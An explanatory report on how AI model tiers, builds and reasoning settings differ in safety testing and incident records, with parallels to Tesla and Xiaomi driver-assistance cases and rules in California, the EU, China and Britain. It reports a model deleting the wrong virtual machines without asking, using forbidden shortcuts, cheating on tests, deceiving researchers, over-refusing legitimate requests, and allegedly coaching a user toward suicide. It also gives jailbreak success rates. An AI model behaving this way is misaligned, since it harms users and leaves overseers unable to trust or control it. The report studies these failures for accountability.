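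The Gavalas case is the only one in which the upgrade is part of the story. According to CBS News, Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans, and within days the chatbot was allegedly speaking to him as if they were a couple. IBTimes UK reported that the complaint alleges Gemini encouraged him to upgrade to Google AI Ultra when he asked about doing so for "true AI companionship". He activated Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model, on 15 August.

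It is hard to tell whether the better model made things worse. In Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the family says the tone changed when Gavalas began using Gemini Live, the voice feature. He therefore got a new model, a new plan and the voice feature at around the same time. Google also gave free users some access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model and the plan were separate factors. Google said that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. Google could check its logs to see which model wrote each reply and whether the replies changed before or after the upgrade.

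### Grok and payment as a safeguard

Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI offered a paid tier as the remedy, and on 9 January 2026 Grok began replying to people on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images there.

X argued that limiting the feature to paying subscribers made abusers easier to hold accountable, since subscribers leave a name and payment details. The limit probably also reduced the number of images, because most users do not pay. But a fake image harms the person in it equally whether or not its maker pays. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, and called the move insulting to victims. A European Commission spokesperson said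 the Commission did not want to see such images with or without a subscription.

The restriction was also incomplete, since reporters found that non-paying users could still edit images through Grok's own app and website. A few days later, X announced that it was blocking the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, including subscribers. It addressed the harm more directly because it limited what the tool would do rather than who could use it.

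A payment check differs from the "trusted-access" check that OpenAI uses for GPT-Rosalind. A bank card can help police find someone afterwards, but nobody can tell from it what that person intends to do. If a feature is dangerous no matter who uses it, it is still dangerous when only paying customers can use it.

### What an incident record would need

In the Florida case, Tesla argued that the jury should not hear about other crashes unless the cars had the same hardware and software versions of Autopilot. Before deciding, Bloom told the plaintiffs to list, for each crash, the model and year of the car, whether Autopilot was on, the type of collision and how that version of Autopilot differed from McGee's. Her list is a good start for an incident record about cars, but a chatbot record would need more because the system can change between messages.

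| What to record | Why it matters | Who can know |
|---|---|---|
| Model and build | Two builds of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once | The company; users may see the name but not the build |
| Plan, and whether the user was logged in | Limits, default models and safeguards differ | The user and the company |
| Reasoning effort | The same model can give better or worse answers | The user, if they chose it; otherwise the company |
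| Router or fallback decisions | Two models may have written one conversation | The company, for each message |
| Safeguards and instructions in force | They can change while the model's name stays the same | The company |

Public incident records are much less detailed. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, groups news reports about the same event and lists the alleged developer, deployer and people harmed. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including some on the harm, the people affected and the AI system. Neither has a standard field for a customer's subscription plan, reasoning effort or routing. Someone filing a report could put these in the description, but researchers could not easily search or count them.

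The OECD also runs an incident monitor that gathers news automatically. The AI-generated summary in its entry on the Xiaomi crash, *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), mentions an "AI-assisted driving system" but not that the car was the standard version or that it had no lidar. TechNode had published both details three months earlier. Someone comparing lidar and camera systems from these summaries alone would not know which group this crash belonged to.

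Adding fields would help only if someone could fill them in. A grieving family may have the chat history and a bank statement showing the plan, but not a log of the router's decisions. In practice, the company would have to attach the technical details to each conversation and release them when someone reported harm.

### What outsiders can infer about the model

Researchers have tried to detect from a model's answers whether a provider has swapped it for another. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected answers from a known copy of a model and from a commercial service, then measured how similar they were. One measure they used is

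$$D^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the known copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, $k$ scores how similar two answers are, and $E$ is an average. If both run the same model, answers from different sources are as alike as answers from the same source, and $D^2$ is zero.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as quantisation about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original models. Some of the differences may have come from technical faults rather than deliberate swaps.

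This works for Llama because anyone can download the original. Outsiders have no copy of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare with. They could compare a service with itself on different dates, which might reveal that something had changed but not what the new model was.

Routing makes detection much harder. If a service sends a share $q$ of messages to a substitute and the rest to the expected model, $D^2$ shrinks to $q^2$ times its full value. When $q$ is 10%, $D^2$ is one hundredth as large, so an auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers. A test of maths questions would not detect a router that switches only for emotional messages.

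*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, also found that tests based on text alone could not reliably detect quantised copies or occasional substitution, and that a provider that recognised an audit could give the auditor the real model. Asking a model its name is unreliable too, since models often give the wrong one. The researchers suggested running models on secure hardware that can certify which software produced an answer. A provider could in principle attach such a certificate to every reply.

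All these methods need many answers from a service that is still running, so none can identify which model wrote a single reply last year. That is what a court or a family would usually want to know.

### What one case can prove about tiers

One well-documented case can disprove a general claim. McGee's testimony shows that a driver can know he is responsible for the car and still expect it to save him. If a court accepted the Gavalas family's account, their case would show that buying a company's most expensive plan does not reliably protect someone in crisis. But neither case could show how often such things happen, or whether they are more common on one tier than another.

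To show that the tier mattered, someone has to work out what another tier would have done. Suppose researchers sent the same dangerous message 100 times to each model, and the paid model gave a harmful reply 20 times and the free model 5 times. If the test matched the original conditions, the chance that the free model would have avoided the harmful reply in a case like this is at least 15 in 20, or 75%. If both models had given 20 harmful replies, the test would give no reason to blame the tier.

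This is feasible for one message but much harder for months of conversation. A different first reply might have led the person to write something else or close the app. The model may also behave differently the second time, as Stanford SPIRALS found when it replayed harmful conversations. Cars are easier to compare because a concrete barrier does not change in response to the driver, so engineers can test two versions of an SU7 against the same one.

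Proving trust transfer would also require evidence about the other tiers the person knew. McGee testified about what had shaped his beliefs, but he did not trace his belief about parked cars to any other package. Chat histories may be better evidence than testimony, because users sometimes tell a chatbot why they trust it, and they do so before anything has gone wrong.

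## What developers' safety reports cover for each tier

Developers can test all their models on the same prompts before release, and they publish many of the results in system cards. A result in a card may come from a different model than the one a customer is using, or from the same model at a different setting. Developers may not be able to run those tests later, because the company may have retired the model by the time a court asks which one wrote a harmful reply.

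### Using one model's results for another

Safety testing takes a lot of computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of AI chip time just to search for prompts that would get round its safeguards. Developers therefore often rely on proxy evaluation, which means using one variant's test results as evidence about an untested one.

Proxy evaluation can work well for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer gives its strongest model good tools and as much reasoning time as it can use, and the model still falls short of a danger threshold. A weaker model should fall short too:

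$$c_{\text{weak}} \le c_{\text{strong}} < \theta$$

Here $c$ is what each model can do at its best and $\theta$ is the threshold. If the strong model crosses the threshold, however, the weak one may or may not cross it too, so the developer has to test the weak model or assume that it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also tested the cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, whose ratings could not be inferred from Astra's, and rated both High, one level lower.

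The assumption that the weaker model is weaker at everything relevant also needs checking. OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. But the High tests cover troubleshooting laboratory work and the Critical tests cover predicting how proteins and viruses behave, so a model could be worse at one and better at the other. Among the three models given the Critical tests, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on another.

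OpenAI's decision still looks reasonable because, on each Critical test, the best model missed the threshold by more than the difference between the best and worst models. Luna would have had to do far better than the stronger models in its family to reach the threshold.

Behavioural safety does not follow the order of ability in this way. The GPT-5.6 card from July gives separate results for the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap Luna. As failure rates, some of them are:

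| Failure | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply broke OpenAI's policy in a simulated conversation about self-harm | 14.4% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Reply to a difficult prompt broke the policy on gore | 29.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| Model overwrote a user's changes or data during a task | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Like OpenAI's other safety tests, these use unusually hard cases. Sol's results alone would have led a reader to expect Luna to handle self-harm worse, and users' files more carefully, than it did. Terra, which was neither the strongest nor the weakest model, had the lowest failure rate on self-harm.

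### Why a weaker model can still be easier to misuse

A limit on what a model can do is not a limit on how readily it does it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get round that training. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models on a fixed set of jailbreaks and, separately, on their ability to attack computer systems:

| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
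|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Resisted high-risk biology jailbreaks | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Resisted cybersecurity jailbreaks | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The biology jailbreaks worked on Luna almost ten times as often as on Astra. Luna resisted cybersecurity jailbreaks more often than Sol did, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

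A rough calculation shows how Luna, the weaker model, could be more useful to an attacker than Sol. In a test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols, Sol was right 45.3% of the time and Luna 38.6%. Suppose an attacker gets useful help only if the jailbreak works and the model's answer is right. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 6% for Sol and 10% for Luna. These are not estimates of real risk, because the two tests used different questions and OpenAI designed the jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models. But a developer that measured only capability would have ranked Sol as more useful to an attacker.

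OpenAI also puts different filters around different models. In July it described new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and it named only Sol and Terra as having them. When its cybersecurity filters blocked a prompt, OpenAI let users retry it on a less capable model. This helps people whose requests were harmless, but it probably also sends more borderline requests to weaker models, so how well those models refuse is especially important.

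### What OpenAI's test settings leave out

For its August card, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort and capability tests at the highest. Maximum effort suits the capability tests because these proxy evaluations need to establish an upper limit. Running the safety tests at the lowest effort gives a fair picture of what most people get, but not of the worst case. A subscriber who sets the slider to High is using a setting the safety tests did not cover.

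More reasoning may make a model safer, since it has more chance to consider the rules before answering. But in July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a programming agent inside the company, took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspected that Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts was part of the cause. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

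OpenAI has partly filled this gap by testing agents at maximum effort. In one test, it gave models difficult hacking exercises with a planted shortcut that they were forbidden to use. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%, while no GPT-6 model tried. These results are weak evidence of how a model at high effort would respond to a person in distress.

Most of the safety scores also leave out ChatGPT's filters, so they describe a model rather than a whole plan. The cards include even less about what happens when ChatGPT changes model during a conversation. OpenAI could test this with the method it used to forecast how Sol would behave after release. It took users' real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had Sol write a new one. An automated grader then counted policy violations. The forecast for harassment was about 8.6 violations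 per 100,000 turns. As a check, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo its own replies, and the violation rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

In the July card, OpenAI made this forecast only for Sol. It could measure what happens at a fallback by having Luna finish conversations that Sol had started. OpenAI could also use this method to estimate how often Luna's ordinary replies break the rules, which is important because most of its users get Luna.

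Outside testers also tend to get access to the flagship. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR lists access only to Sol, so its finding is not evidence about the free tier.

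### Coverage since GPT-5

OpenAI's system cards have come to cover the cheaper models much more fully. In August 2025, the GPT-5 card dealt mainly with gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking and left most results for the smaller models to an appendix, although many free users must have used the mini models as fallbacks. That November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered the fast and the reasoning model together. It also mentioned GPT-5.1 Auto, which chose between them.

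The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 put Sol, Terra and Luna side by side in most tables and rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It was the first card to let readers compare the tiers of one ChatGPT generation on dozens of measures in the main text.

The GPT-6 card that OpenAI published on 3 September covered only Astra. OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna on 22 September, the same day it released those two models, so nobody was using them without published results. The appendix gives detailed results on jailbreaks, health, factual errors and agents' behaviour.

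OpenAI's safety reporting still has gaps for Luna. OpenAI left Luna out of the Critical biology tests and, as with earlier small models, out of its tests of whether a model can control what its written reasoning reveals. It also replayed about 50,000 internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Sol to look for misbehaviour, but reported no such exercise for Luna. These omissions make some sense if Luna does less unsupervised work inside OpenAI, but customers can also use Luna as an agent.

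The right results have become harder to find as more have been published. GPT-6 Luna's first results are in a card published under Astra's name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of both models from 7 October, and the company's safety site, *Deployment safety*, lists a further addendum for Luna dated 29 October. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether free users have GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna, so those users could reasonably be unsure which of five documents applies.

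Builds with the same name can have considerably different scores. On the health test for clinicians' questions, Luna scored 55.7 in the July card and 44.1 in the August one. The cause could be the new build, a lower reasoning setting, or both. Readers would not have to guess if cards listed the build, the reasoning setting and the plans that use them beside each score.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

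Coverage of cheap models improved, but the most expensive option had less coverage. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and published only one system card with them, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Two outside researchers soon objected that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, which they said was probably the best system in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and running cyberattacks.

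They had discovered the problem by accident. While evaluating another model, they meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison, but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost about $6,000. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. When they looked for official safety results to compare with theirs, they found that Pro had no card either.

The researchers did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters also covered it. They objected to leaving the best system out of published scores because people who track AI risk use those scores to judge how close the best systems are to being dangerous. Without the best system's scores, those people will overestimate how much time is left.

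Others replied that Pro probably runs the Thinking model several times in parallel, like the pro setting of GPT-5, rather than being a separate model. Anyone can do something similar by sending Thinking the same question many times and asking a model to choose among the answers. A safety assessment of Thinking should therefore already account for users who do this.

OpenAI had given a similar reason for earlier models. It referred readers of the o3-pro announcement to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro setting and said it had not rerun the safety tests.

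The two researchers accepted the correction and amended their post to say that Pro was probably Thinking with extra computation and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro. They stood by their request for separate results, and the GPT-5 card gave them some support. In that card, OpenAI had made an exception for biology and tested the pro setting, because gpt-5-thinking was close to the High threshold and parallel attempts could raise its scores.

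Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had raised a similar objection to the missing o3-pro card. He said that companies publish "system" cards because more than the model matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. This seems right. Sharing an underlying model is a good reason to expect similar behaviour, but customers pay for Pro because its results are better, and a reader can't tell from Thinking's scores how much better Pro is at a dangerous task.

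OpenAI was clearer in its card for the next model, GPT-5.5. It said that results for the base model generally apply to Pro, and that it tests Pro separately in certain cases where the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. This rule is sensible if OpenAI also says which cases it tested.

### Whether extra computation can cross a threshold

Several attempts help most on questions that a model gets right some of the time. If a model answers question $j$ correctly with probability $p_j$, and the system always recognises a right answer when it has one, the average score on $N$ questions after $n$ attempts is

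$$S_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right]$$

How much extra attempts would raise a model's score depends on how its chance of success varies between questions. On one of the High biology tests, a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Sol scored 44.4%, below the threshold of 54%. If it had a 44.4% chance of answering each question correctly, two attempts per question would raise its score to 69%. If it always answered the same 44.4% of questions correctly and always failed the rest, more attempts would not raise its score at all. The real effect is presumably somewhere in between.

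To reach 54% in the first case, the system would also have to pick the right answer about 70% of the time when only one of Sol's two answers was right. Choosing at random would leave the score at 44.4%.

So extra computation can take a system over a threshold, but only if the base setting already scores fairly close to it and wrong answers are easy to spot. Some of OpenAI's tests already account for extra computation. For example, OpenAI scores one of the High biology tests on the most common answer from 32 attempts, and Sol came within a point of that test's threshold. Neither near miss affected Sol's rating, because Sol passed the other two High biology tests and OpenAI treats it as High anyway.

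OpenAI already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High for biology and cybersecurity and had the matching safeguards in place, so GPT-5.4 Pro could not have crossed either High threshold unnoticed. It was still unclear whether Pro came near the Critical threshold. Critical is far above High, and a handful of parallel attempts probably would not have been enough to reach it, but only a test of Pro could have confirmed that. The separate biology tests were more important for GPT-5 because its base model was near the High threshold.

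Extra attempts could also change how a system behaves. Suppose a model resists a dangerous prompt 97.3% of the time, as Astra did with the biology jailbreaks. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one complies is 13%. A system that selects the most complete answer might then choose that one over the refusals. Users of cheaper tiers can retry a prompt by hand, and OpenAI has a test for repeated attacks that a model passes only if it resists every attempt. But that test measures what a persistent attacker can get, not which answer the Pro setting would select for an ordinary subscriber.

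### GPT-6.1: the strongest model held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its strongest new model was not safe enough to release, but that a weaker one from the same series was. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

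GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*), and GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for Terra on banned content, jailbreaks, health and alignment, which here means whether a model acts as its users and developers intend.

Judging the whole 6.1 series by one model could have misled OpenAI. It would have held back Sol and Terra too if it had treated Astra's behaviour as a proxy for the series, and it might have released Astra if it had tested only Sol and assumed that a more capable model would behave at least as well. The shared version number does not show how closely the three models are related.

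Developers publish system cards for the models they release, so the cards mostly describe models that passed. A reader who saw only the cards for the 6.1 series would not learn that its largest model had failed, or by how much.

Capability results also go out of date quickly as cheap models improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at programming, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. Its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra equals GPT-6 Astra on a test of computer-based professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Neither comparison covers hacking, but OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity less than a month before it released GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone who assumed that a model called Sol must be well below that level would be relying on results for an older Sol.

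By November OpenAI had a new Astra it was willing to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra and Sol together from the start, including in a test called Blocker Deception.

### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic have also tended to test mainly their strongest models for dangerous capabilities, while checking behaviour across more of their models. The clearest examples are from 2025. Both companies have changed their models since then, and Anthropic's now include Fable and Mythos, so coverage may now be better or worse.

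Google sells Gemini in versions called Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, in descending order of size. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google concentrated its dangerous-capability tests on Pro, following the usual approach of using the largest version to estimate an upper limit. It also reported Flash's behaviour separately. Those results showed, as tests of Pro alone would not have, that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images.

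Google handled its most expensive option differently from how OpenAI handled Pro, publishing a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google reported that it had enough technical knowledge in some areas of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to reach an early warning level, which Google had not reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the best public sign that a top tier built around extra computation can need its own assessment. However, the extra computation may not explain the whole difference, because Google had also trained Deep Think to make better use of long reasoning.

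Anthropic has set safeguards separately for each model. In May 2025 it described Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in one system card, but applied its stricter protections against weapons misuse only to Opus. In October it published a separate card for its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and again used the lighter protections because it judged the model less dangerous. In the company's automated tests, Haiku also misbehaved less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic could not have learned by testing only the larger models.

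## Rules on names, tests and incident reports

Developers have mostly chosen for themselves which models to test and what to publish. Lawmakers have started to set minimum requirements for safety reports, and they also regulate what carmakers may call their products. Few of these rules mention tiers, but several affect products sold in tiers.

### California's case against Tesla

Since January 2023, a California statute has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They also may not suggest that the feature does things it doesn't do. A basic package might break this second rule if its name suggested it had the abilities of the fuller one, even though the driver has to supervise both.

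The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over advertising that began in May 2021. Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. In December the DMV agreed that both names were misleading but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

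California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences. Carscoops (2026) noted that Tesla had also discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada. The case about the name therefore ended with one fewer tier on sale, though Tesla may also have wanted more people to subscribe to the fuller package.

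The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported Tesla's argument that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. This argument had little to do with whether the names misled anyone. Tesla also claimed a free speech right to use them, but American courts generally don't protect misleading advertising, so that defence depends on whether the names were misleading.

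Tesla's lawyers said at a hearing in June 2024 that numerous disclosures told drivers to supervise the system, according to Claims Journal. The AAA Foundation's road experiment gives both sides some support. Nearly all its drivers knew they had to watch the road, but the more ambitious branding still raised their expectations of the car.

The lawyers also said that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. But Musk has admitted that cars with Hardware 3 would need new computers to drive unsupervised, which undercuts this argument.

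The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *“Self-Driving” Means Self-Driving* that the term has a settled meaning. He documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that it correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. If he is right, the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contradicts itself, and the DMV settled for too small a change.

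However, a consensus among experts doesn't show what customers understand. Most vehicle owners in J.D. Power's 2021 survey confused full automation with driver assistance. The name might lead those people to expect less than an engineer would. They might also have learned the wrong meaning from advertising.

Tesla sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that the company had complied. Tesla filed the suit in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. The IIHS telephone survey is evidence about "Autopilot", but it did not test "Full Self-Driving" or the disclosures that buyers see.

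Buyers who sued over Tesla's self-driving claims lost in two courts in October 2026. A US appeals court threw out the order that had let Californian customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nobody had proved that all the buyers saw the same statement about their cars' hardware. Less than two weeks later, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 owners. It found that the Full Self-Driving package had never promised driving without human involvement, according to Colliander's *Domstol* (2026).

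These rulings conflict with the DMV's decision less than they seem to. The American court decided whether the buyers could sue as a group, and the Korean court decided what Tesla had promised to deliver. A company can deliver everything in its contract and still use a misleading name.

### Naming rules in China and Britain

In April 2025, soon after the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash, China's industry ministry told about 60 representatives of the car industry not to exaggerate what their systems could do. It told them to stop advertising "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" and to use the term "combined driver assistance" with the system's level. In August the ministry and the market regulator proposed written rules against names or advertising that suggest a driver can treat such a system as autonomous, or that the system has functions it lacks.

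Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and it can reserve certain words for them. A company that used a reserved word to promote an unauthorised vehicle would commit an offence. Marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself would also be an offence, even if it used no reserved words. The Act leaves the list of words to later regulations. In 2025 the government consulted on protecting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", and it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

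All three governments focus mainly on the boundary between assistance and automation. That is the most dangerous boundary to get wrong, but it doesn't separate two Level 2 packages, since both are assistance. Xiaomi could truthfully describe its systems with and without lidar as "combined driver assistance", and a buyer would still not know which one could detect a barrier in the dark. The rules against claiming functions that a system lacks are more useful for telling tiers apart, though a regulator would need to show that a shared name amounts to such a claim.

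None of these rules covers chatbots. General laws against misleading advertising apply to them, but a company can truthfully advertise its best model without drawing much attention to the different model free users get.

### When the EU accepts one model's tests for another

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

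CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had said it would not sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying duties in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

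A developer that follows the Code normally assesses the risks of each model in full before release. It may do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

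The developer then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from differences too small to raise the risk materially;
- no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably make it materially more dangerous.

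The third condition covers a case that capability scores miss. GPT-6 Luna is less capable than GPT-6 Astra but much more vulnerable to biology jailbreaks. Knowing this, OpenAI could not treat Luna as similarly safe for biological risk based on its lower biology score alone. It would have to show that Luna's lower capability made up for its greater vulnerability to jailbreaks.

A model that qualifies escapes some duties:

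| Duty under the Code | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Have outside experts evaluate the model before release | Lifted |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Lifted |
| Update the report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Lifted if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Lifted |
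| Report to the EU's AI Office | Remains, with a written justification of the comparison |
| Report serious incidents | Remains |

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Outside evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the most dangerous models. The exemption from publishing is harder to defend, because cheap models are the most likely to qualify and are also the ones most people use. The full report goes to the AI Office, so a regulator may know much more about a free tier than its users can find out. CSET criticised the Code's limited disclosure more generally, because even for models that aren't exempt, the developer has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

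Samwald and colleagues require the report to describe each version of a model on the market, including differences in risks and safeguards. Developers must also report how test scores compare across versions and settings. For the risk assessment, a "model" includes its most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that are "used widely", which could include the one behind a free plan.

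The Code lists more computing power at the time of use as an example of a change that may require an updated report. A setting like GPT-5.4 Pro could therefore need its own assessment even if it uses the same model as a cheaper setting. But the developer only has to update the report if the change materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

The Code is mainly about catastrophes. Every developer must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of many people. Developers must also look for other risks, and consider examples such as public mental health. A free model that often made mistakes about drug interactions might never count as a systemic risk, even though those mistakes could hurt many people one at a time.

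### Which variants California and New York cover

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. The threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European one. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a retrained version of a frontier model is still a frontier model, however small the retraining.

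A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. A system card can serve as the report. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. OpenAI published a second card for the August build of GPT-5.6 Sol, but another company might decide that a similar update needed no new report.

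New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version applied directly to some cheap tiers. Its definition included models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that clause and uses California's definition.

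For example, suppose a company trains a flagship model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It then spends $8 million to train a small model from scratch on the flagship's answers, using $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

| Variant | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Needs a report | Needs a report |
| Retrained build of the flagship | Needs a new report if "substantially modified" | Needs an updated report if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
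| Small model | Appears to need none | Needs a report, but may qualify as "similarly safe or safer" |
| Flagship with more reasoning effort | Probably needs no separate report | As for the retrained build |

Under New York's original clause, the small model would have needed one too. The word "appears" is needed because neither state's text specifies whether the computation used to train the teacher counts towards the student's total. Someone could argue that the student depends on all the computation that went into the flagship, but a model trained from scratch does not seem to be a modification of an earlier one.

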